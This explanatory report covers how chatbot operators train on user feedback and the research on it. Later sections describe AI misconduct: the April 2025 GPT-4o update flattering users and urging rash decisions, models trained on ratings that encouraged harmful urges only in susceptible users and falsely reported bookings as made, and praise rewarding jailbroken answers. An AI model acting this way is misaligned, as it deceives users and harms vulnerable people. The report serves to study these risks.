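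Anthropic may train on chats from personal Claude accounts if the user allows it. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models it uses to enforce its rules. It does not use incognito chats to improve Claude. When someone clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using it. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can switch off the rating buttons for everyone in their organisation.

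At Google, the main control is a setting called "Keep activity". Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in October 2026, says that people who turn it off also stop the company from using their future chats to improve its AI models, unless they submit feedback. Google then collects the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even any unrelated to the feedback, including uploaded files and content from connected apps. Trained staff review this material, and Google keeps the reviewed material for up to three years.

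Such rules also affect what the companies learn. If users who have opted out vote at the rates in the earlier example, 36% of the answers they rate are unsatisfactory, compared with 10% of all the answers they receive, so what the operator sees from them overrepresents unsatisfactory answers. Users who know that a rating shares the conversation may not vote at all, especially after discussing something private.

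Microsoft lets users of its consumer Copilot chatbot opt out of model training at any time. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* cites combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections as an example of what its models can learn from. BGR reported that Meta planned to train on adults' conversations with Meta AI in the European Union and to let people object through a form.

Similar rules apply to coding assistants. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from April 24 it would train on data from its Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. The data includes what users type, what the assistant produces, code snippets and the surrounding context. The change did not apply to Business and Enterprise plans.

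The policies are clearer about thumbs than about other reactions. OpenAI, for example, does not say whether regenerating an answer counts as feedback that it may use even if the user has opted out.

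## 2024 to 2026: whether corrections typed by users can train a chatbot

People who get a wrong answer from a chatbot often type a reply such as "that's wrong, use the other formula". The operator can learn more from such a reply than from a thumbs-down, because it may identify both the mistake and the fix. Researchers call this naturally occurring feedback, since users give it during a conversation without being asked or clicking a button. It is common, but since 2024 researchers have disagreed about whether training on it makes a chatbot better.

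### Finding the remarks in chat logs

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) divides the remarks into five types. One of the researchers labelled the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. Removing chats that were offensive or not in English left 223, and 77 of these contained 101 pieces of feedback in total.

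| Type of remark | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted…" | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted…" | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Praise was rare, probably because correcting a chatbot can get the user a better answer and thanking it can't.

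To collect more examples, the researchers gave Mixtral, an open language model, conversations and a description of the five types, and had it quote each piece of feedback and name its type. A program then discarded any quotation that did not occur in the user's messages. On the hand-labelled chats, Mixtral returned 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, a precision of 43%. It found 57% of the 101 real cases, a measure called recall. When the prompt left out the types and asked only for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, and none of them matched the human labels.

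The method produced 173,859 examples when applied to the whole collection. If its precision stayed the same, only about 75,000 of these would count as feedback by the human labeller's standard. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that many of the others are debatable. In one chat, the model explained how it worked and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" This could be a new question or a sign that the explanation had left something out.

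The researchers then trained three models, with 1.4 to 7 billion weights, to imitate 8,448 answers that users had praised. A human rater compared each trained model with its original version on 100 prompts and preferred the trained one 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the time. But the original versions had learned only to continue text, so almost any collection of chats would have taught them to answer people. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen chats instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for training on praised answers, so most of the improvement did not depend on the feedback. Training on complaints as well, with the method for unpaired ratings described earlier, raised the figure to 79%. This training counted each complaint as a thumbs-down and did not use what the user had written.

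### Missed complaints and misplaced praise

Liu, Zhang and Choi challenged this approach in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from the LMSYS collection and 34 from WildChat, a set of logs from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. More than half of the later messages contained feedback. That proportion does not apply to chats in general, because the LMSYS conversations came from the earlier study's labelled examples of feedback.

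The complete labels showed how much an automatic detector missed. With the 2024 prompt, GPT-4o-mini found 27.0% of the messages that contained feedback. An improved prompt with worked examples raised this to 35.9% but lowered precision from 76.0% to 61.1%. For every 100 messages with feedback, GPT-4o-mini with the improved prompt would find about 36 and wrongly flag about 23 others.

Rewarding every answer that users praise could also weaken a chatbot's safeguards. Liu and colleagues used the detector to collect 1,000 requests that had led to praise from each set of logs and compared them with random requests. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for not refusing an improper request. Many of these requests in the LMSYS logs were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a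 model to break its own rules.

The size of this risk is uncertain. In the test on fully labelled conversations, only 26% of the messages the detector marked as praise were actually praise, so much of the sample probably contained no praise.

### Rewriting an answer with the complaint

Liu and colleagues next tested whether the content of a complaint could produce a better answer. From each set of logs, they took 1,000 cases in which a user had complained. They had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the original chatbots, rewrite the original answer using the complaint and also write a new answer from the request alone. A reward model then scored both answers.

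On the LMSYS data, the rewrite beat the fresh answer in 48% of comparisons when the scorer received the complaint and in 19% when it did not. On WildChat, the figures were 44% and 9%.

The lower figures are hard to interpret. If someone asks for a summary and then complains that it is too long, a scorer given only the request has no basis for preferring a shorter one. The 48% and 44% figures are stronger evidence against the rewrites, because the scorer was told what the user had wanted and still did not favour them. One possible reason is that a stronger model often avoids the mistake without help. Its fresh answers beat the originals in 81% of LMSYS comparisons and 89% of WildChat comparisons. A rewrite also starts from the weaker model's text and may keep its other faults.

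The researchers then trained two models with 7 billion weights, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations at a time. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers. Higher scores are better on both tests, and WildBench scores can be negative.

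| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, fresh answers to random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, rewrites using the complaints | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
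| WildChat, fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, rewrites using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Rewrites gave the best MT-Bench score in three of the four combinations of model and log. In the fourth, Mistral trained on LMSYS, the significant difference was a decline, although the paper cites its significance tests as confirmation that complaints help on MT-Bench. On WildBench, rewrites always did worst of the three kinds of training data, and they left Vicuna below its starting score. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, which required no feedback.

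Liu and colleagues suggest that training on rewrites encourages a model to guess at unstated wishes, which could make it follow detailed requests less closely. Suppose someone asks for a packing list and then complains that it left out things for the baby. The rewritten list includes nappies, and the training example pairs it with the original request, which never mentioned a baby. A model trained on that example may add nappies to packing lists for other people who haven't mentioned a baby.

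### The reply: the judge misses the correction

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that corrections do help, but the usual way of comparing answers hides the benefit. They had two models revise 1,000 answers that users had complained about in real chats, once with the complaint and once without it. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, fixed it in 53% with the complaint and 26% without it.

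They then had a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare each pair of revisions without showing it the complaint. For the larger model, the judge preferred the revision written without the complaint in 55% of cases and the one written with it in 33%. When only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the issue, the judge chose that revision in 34% of the larger model's 215 cases and 54% of the smaller model's 274.

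In a second experiment, the researchers planted errors in 2,000 answers to difficult prompts, so they knew what a correct fix would be. For example, they changed a database command so that it deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. A simulated complaint that explained how to fix the error raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 49% to 81%. A complaint that only said the answer was wrong raised the rates by about 3 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

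The judge made mistakes here too. When only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the planted error, the judge chose that revision in 55% of the larger model's cases and 81% of the smaller model's. But when the planted error was the only difference between two answers, it chose the original over the faulty version at least 96.6% of the time. The revisions differed in many other ways, and those written without the complaint had a higher proportion of style changes, which may have affected the judge's choices.

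Judges also seem more likely to miss errors that they could not have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the fixed answer in 87.7% of cases where it could correct the error unaided, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint. If user complaints mostly matter for errors that models can't fix on their own, a judge model will be least reliable at recognizing the improvements that come from users.

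### How far the reply holds

The fix rates on real chats favour the revisions written with the complaint, because the model that decided whether an issue was fixed was given the same complaint. The test therefore measures whether the revision did what the user asked, which may not have made the answer correct. If the user was mistaken and the chatbot changed its answer to match, the revision could still count as a fix.

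Human checks of these decisions gave very different results on planted and real errors. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the human and the model was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for the 63 real cases. If each judged that 80% of revisions fixed the error, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 76%.

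Such mistakes in the answer key can make a judge look worse than it is, as mislabelled test mail did with spam filters. If the model wrongly failed one in ten of the larger model's successful revisions written without the complaint, about 69 of the 215 cases would not belong in the group, because both revisions had solved the problem. Even if the judge had picked the revision without the complaint in all 69, it would have chosen correctly in only 73 of the remaining 146 cases, or 50%. The judge's weakness would be smaller than reported but still serious. The evidence from planted errors is more reliable, although people did not check the judge's choices in either experiment; the annotators found the long answers too difficult to compare.

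The reply also explains only some of Liu's results. The judge in the 2026 study did not receive the complaint, so its choices resemble Liu's comparisons at 19% and 9%. In the comparisons at 48% and 44%, Liu's scorer received the complaint, but the scorer was a small open reward model that may have used the complaint poorly. Those comparisons also compared the rewrite with a fresh answer, whereas both versions in the 2026 experiment were revisions of the same faulty answer.

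The two studies also chose complaints differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first used a model to classify whether each complaint would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% passed. A person who checked 165 of these classifications considered 86.1% correct. The experiment on real chats used only the complaints that passed. Liu and colleagues did not apply such a filter, so their training data could include many personal wishes like the one about the baby's nappies.

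More fundamentally, the 2026 experiment trained no models. Each revision started with a complaint about the answer being revised, whereas a trained model has to give a better first answer, often to a different problem, before anyone has complained. If a user writes "use the other formula", a chatbot can fix the calculation immediately without learning when that formula applies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but Liu's WildBench results show that using complaints to rewrite training answers can make a model worse.

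### Deciding whom a correction should affect

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep personal wishes out of the model's default behaviour. A language model splits each complaint into separate points, then compares each point with the original request. The system treats a point as an error to fix for everyone if every fully valid answer would have to satisfy it, and as a conditional wish if it only selects among valid answers. It ignores points that are unrelated, contradictory or unclear.

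Suppose a user asks for a short explanation of photosynthesis and replies to the chatbot's answer, "Plants take in carbon dioxide, not oxygen, for this. Also compare it to a kitchen, and write me a poem about rain." The factual correction should change the model's normal answers. The kitchen comparison suits some readers, and the poem is a new request.

Li and colleagues store the two useful kinds of change in separate adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an unchanged model. One adapter learns the general corrections. The other takes the request and the first adapter's answer and checks for a conditional wish that applies but that the answer does not yet meet. If it finds one, it gives instructions for one revision. Li and colleagues report strong results on two benchmarks, one of which uses simulated feedback. The method depends heavily on the first step, because the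 same model that made the mistake has to identify which complaints describe a real error.

### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on real conversations without rewriting any answers. Their method compares the model's probabilities for each word, or piece of a word, in the original answer before and after the user's next message becomes part of the prompt:

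training signal = log (probability with the next message / probability without it)

Suppose a model begins a draft email with "Hey", a word it had given a probability of 20%. If the user replies "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone", adding that reply to the prompt might reduce the probability to 2%. The signal is −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely when the model receives only the original request. A word whose probability doubles gets a signal of +0.69 and becomes more likely. If the user moves on to an unrelated question, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns little from that message.

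The researchers trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations from a curated set weighted towards complaints and requests for revision. For comparison, they trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Before training | Curated chats | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
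| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These results answer part of Liu's objection. Real follow-up messages improved a model that could already chat, and the improvement did not come from copying a stronger model. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas the new method raised it to 46.1 but lowered its maths and coding score from 9.0 to 7.8. Curated chats worked better than random ones, which suggests that the feedback itself contributed.

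But most of the gains were modest, and the largest were on tests scored by judge models. The researchers did not test the trained chatbots with live users. On its own, the method also cannot tell a mistaken or hostile correction from a good one, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Turning complaints into rules

A developer can also summarise complaints as rules before training. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who complains that a news report about an academic paper is too technical and ignores the paper's social impact. A language model turns the complaint into two rules, to use an accessible news style and to emphasise the real-world impact, then revises the report to follow them. The system, called UNO, groups conversations with similar requests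 and rules.

For each request in a group, the model writes the rules it would expect without seeing the complaint, and a second model scores how different they are from the user's rules. If the average difference across the group is small, UNO trains an adapter to give better answers directly. It keeps the adapter only if a judge model prefers the adapted model's answers to the original model's often enough. If the difference is large or the adapter fails this check, UNO trains a critic that predicts what users would complain about in a draft. The main model then uses the prediction to revise the draft, so a bad prediction affects one answer without changing how the model normally writes.

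The caution reflects a problem that Wang and colleagues call the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma". A complaint the model would never have predicted may contain knowledge it lacks or may be wrong, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. This makes the 2026 dispute harder to resolve, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider feedback most valuable where models miss their own errors, and an automatic filter is least able to check complaints about those errors.

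Wang and colleagues tested UNO mainly with simulated users. On requests that needed long answers, UNO raised Qwen3-8B's normalised score from 74.4 to 77.1. Imitating the revised answers lowered the score to 70.0, and training on preference pairs lowered it to 70.4. Storing the rules and adding the most relevant ones to each prompt lowered it to 71.5 with one search method and 72.4 with another. On requests for short answers, imitation raised the score from 72.4 to 75.0, and UNO raised it to 76.3.

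UNO also did best on a set of real chats. That test used a reward model built from user satisfaction labels to compare the new answers with the logged ones, so it predicted which answers users would like but didn't check whether they were correct.

### When the user cannot see the failure

All these methods assume that users notice mistakes and react to them. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when they don't. Small language models worked on 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that appeared to succeed. The study followed 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

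In some of the runs, a separate model used the user's reactions to choose which attempts to train on. An early version mistook "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" for full praise. In an online shopping task, the next version still mistook polite resignation for success, and three of its five runs collapsed after one night of training on failures. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes. They then declined slowly, even though few failures had got into the training data. The cause may have been too few examples. By day 60 they were no better than models that judged their own work.

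The shopping users knew whether they had received the right product. In a customer service task, the simulated customers saw only the conversation, not the company's database. The third version interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it selected for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. A customer may thank a chatbot for a refund that it never issued, and analyzing the thank-you message cannot reveal this. The operator would have to check its payment records before using the conversation as an example of success.

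## 2023 to 2026: what happens when approval becomes the reward

Some operators now train AI systems to get more favourable reactions from users. Meta has tried this with its chatbot, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has tried it with its coding models. Both reported gains among live users. OpenAI added thumbs ratings to ChatGPT's training in an April 2025 update, and began withdrawing the update four days after its release started because it flattered people and encouraged rash decisions.

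### How a flattering answer can win

Developers usually combine several reward signals into one score. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer points out the flaw and scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for the approval the user is likely to give it. A flattering answer praises the plan and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of w, the totals are:

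honest answer = 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than the honest one on quality but gains 0.4w more from approval, so its total is higher when w is above 0.5, meaning that approval counts for more than half as much as quality. The honest answer scores higher when w is 0.4 (1.00 to 0.96), and the flattering answer scores higher when w is 0.6 (1.14 to 1.10).

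Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so a developer can cross this threshold without raising the weight on approval. If the weight on approval stays at 0.4 and the weight on quality falls from 1 to 0.7, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.76.

Even a slightly higher reward for one kind of answer can change a model's behaviour, because training applies it over many rounds. The point at which flattery starts to score higher also varies by subject. Flattery adds little to a currency conversion, but someone who asks whether their novel is any good may rate praise far above criticism. As approval is given more weight, a model may start to flatter novelists while its answers about currencies stay the same.

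### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been part of ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI tested many small training changes separately, then combined the promising ones in a single model. The April 2025 update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, how ChatGPT remembered its users and how recent the training data was. These included an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

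OpenAI reported the following month that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the invented example, this is like lowering the weight given to quality. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the shift larger.

The combined model generally did well in the company's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But A/B tests of this kind include thumbs ratings, and training had rewarded the model for getting good ratings. The test therefore had the same weakness as testing a spam filter on labels from the kind of people whose labels trained it.

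OpenAI also has expert testers who chat with each new model before its release. Some said this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy either, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company gave the good figures more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model.

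The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

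OpenAI's account does not show how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights or compare versions trained with and without each change. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. The thumbs signal may have been the main cause or the last of several small ones.

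After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. When it released GPT-5 later in 2025, OpenAI reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger thezvi agreed that it had changed but wrote that it "still isn't great".

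### How strongly people prefer agreement

Earlier research had suggested that human raters favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression model then predicted the workers' choices from these features and was right for 71.3% of the pairs it had not been trained on.

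Agreement with the user was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer would win. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

Sharma and colleagues then used 266 misconceptions to test whether the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored true answers above agreeable ones. The model had been trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time.

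Paid workers also tended to choose the correction that came with an explanation, though less reliably when the misconception was harder. They could not look anything up, and the misconceptions were not their own, so the test measured how well a false answer persuades someone who does not already hold it. It did not capture any pleasure people take in hearing that they are right. The false answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts.

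Training with such a reward model does not always increase sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise writing the user claimed to like, and to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, mistakes about poets became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been its only source.

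An answer should agree with a user whose views are correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. On a sample of 299 answers, the model's judgments matched the human majority's about 92% of the time.

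The table covers three public datasets, the first of which Sharma and colleagues had also used. The gap is the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Equally agreeable answers (%) | Overall gap | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
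| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | 39.6 | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 51.8 | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 69.8 | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate, and the averages support this. But the largest gap in the table is for claims that the answer should have corrected. It comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, much as they would in a chatbot app. The two answers usually come from different models, so voters may have been responding to other differences. Even so, a weak average preference would not protect an operator that trains on live votes about people's quarrels from rewarding misplaced agreement.

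The problem can also arise when a language model judges the responses instead of a person. Many developers now train models this way, giving the judge written instructions about what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. The rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. The researchers deliberately chose values that were likely to have this effect.

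### What agreeable answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how agreeable advice affects the person who receives it. In two experiments, 1,605 people in the United States imagined being in a personal conflict adapted from a Reddit post, where users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either supported or criticised that person's behaviour. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either supportive or critical. The supportive version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

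After the live chat, people who had talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received support.

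Participants still rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it. An operator choosing between the two chatbots by their ratings would have released the supportive one.

Making a reply sound friendlier or more machine-like did not change how it affected people's judgement of the conflict. An operator therefore can't fix a sycophantic chatbot just by giving it a cooler tone.

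The researchers compared supportive replies with disapproving ones and left out neutral replies, because people often took those as support. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism, and a tactful answer that explained the other person's view might have scored higher. Some participants in the live chat may also have been right about their own conflicts. The researchers measured what people intended to do after one conversation, so the experiments don't show whether friendships suffered.

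*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model flagged those in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by confirming a theory that neighbours were spying on the user, or by writing the user's entire message to a partner. Each of the three kinds of flagged conversation received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

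The ratings were also above average when users had visibly come to believe something false. Someone who still believes a falsehood has no reason to press thumbs-down. Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that users had acted against their own values. These users often expressed regret, for example about a message they had sent on the chatbot's advice, so they already knew the advice was bad.

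People choose when to vote, as they usually do with user ratings. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Some flagged conversations may simply have been useful, since people often ask for a complete draft of a difficult message.

*Who's in Charge?* also tests whether a reward model passes this preference on to a chatbot. The researchers collected 32 answers from Claude to each of 360 prompts likely to draw such behaviour, then had a standard Anthropic reward model choose among them. Its choices neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of answers that supported the behaviour. The reward model was trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it did not reproduce the preference in the raw thumbs ratings.

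### When only a few users reward harmful answers

Average ratings can also hide the fact that a model treats a few users differently. In an invented example, 100 people who gave up alcohol tell a chatbot they feel like drinking again. Good advice gets an average rating of 0.7 from everyone. Encouragement to drink gets 0.2 from 98 of them and 0.9 from the two who are easily led.

Giving everyone good advice earns a total rating of 70, and encouraging everyone earns 21.4. But if the chatbot can recognise the two susceptible people, it can encourage only them, give everyone else good advice, and earn 70.4. Training to maximise ratings favours this policy. An A/B test would show the average rating rising from 0.700 to 0.704, which looks like a slight improvement.

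*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that training can produce this kind of behaviour. The researchers started with Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated the replies as those users might. The researchers trained the first model on these ratings with KTO, the method for learning from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, then repeated the process with the updated model.

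In one setting, people asked a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge and gave better ratings if it encouraged them. In another, they asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. The other two involved advice about trying something harmful and questions about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four. In the booking task, the model began to report bookings it had not made, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

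For the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, using background information that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged their harmful urges while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so in a version of the experiment that did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

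Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful answers. They also picked situations in which they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that one of the settings was unrealistic. The experiment can't show how many real people would rate a chatbot this way, or how clearly their messages would identify them. It does show that a simple training method can produce targeting from a small minority's ratings, even if the operator doesn't intend it. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion weights, also became more harmful after the same kind of training.

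### What Meta gained by training on hearts

The case for training on live user approval is that paid annotators may not value the same things as users do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on "love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to a reply by pressing and holding it.

Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart. Han and colleagues collected a million examples, increasing the share of replies with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a large Llama 3 model, each with a different weight on hearts. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, so these weights can't be used directly in the earlier formula.

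The three versions then served real users in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version raised the number of hearts from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. The paper's introduction describes an increase of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the aggressive version, which produced that increase, had the largest loss of helpfulness. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions.

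The reward model was also useful for evaluating chatbot versions that Meta had not trained on hearts. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the scores with the change in hearts when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Meta could use the reward model to identify a version that users would like less before releasing it. This is less risky than training with the reward model, because the chatbot doesn't adapt to the reward model's mistakes.

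Hearts also had some connection with longer-term satisfaction. People whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. But people who already enjoy a chatbot may both give hearts and come back, so these figures don't show that earning more hearts makes people return.

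Training on hearts also made the chatbot say goodbye more often, because people often gave a heart to close a friendly conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said it repeatedly while the user was still talking, and one user who greeted the chatbot got a farewell in reply.

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Pang's experiment with BlenderBot mostly had the opposite effect, because it selected replies for a different reaction. Neither system measured whether the user needed a question at that point.

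The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Training on hearts mainly made the chatbot more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. That may benefit someone who wants company. But in relationship support, Cheng's participants gave high ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise, and the number of hearts doesn't show whether users received comfort or bad advice.

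### Why accepted code may be a better signal

Programmers have to use the code they accept from an AI system, so they will often discover and remove a function that fails when the program runs, while someone who gives a heart to a comforting falsehood may never discover the mistake. Code also has a purpose outside the conversation, so an AI system can't make a broken function work by agreeing with the programmer.

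Cursor's Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

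0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training teaches the model when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. The training needs fresh data because its calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect the next batch of reactions.

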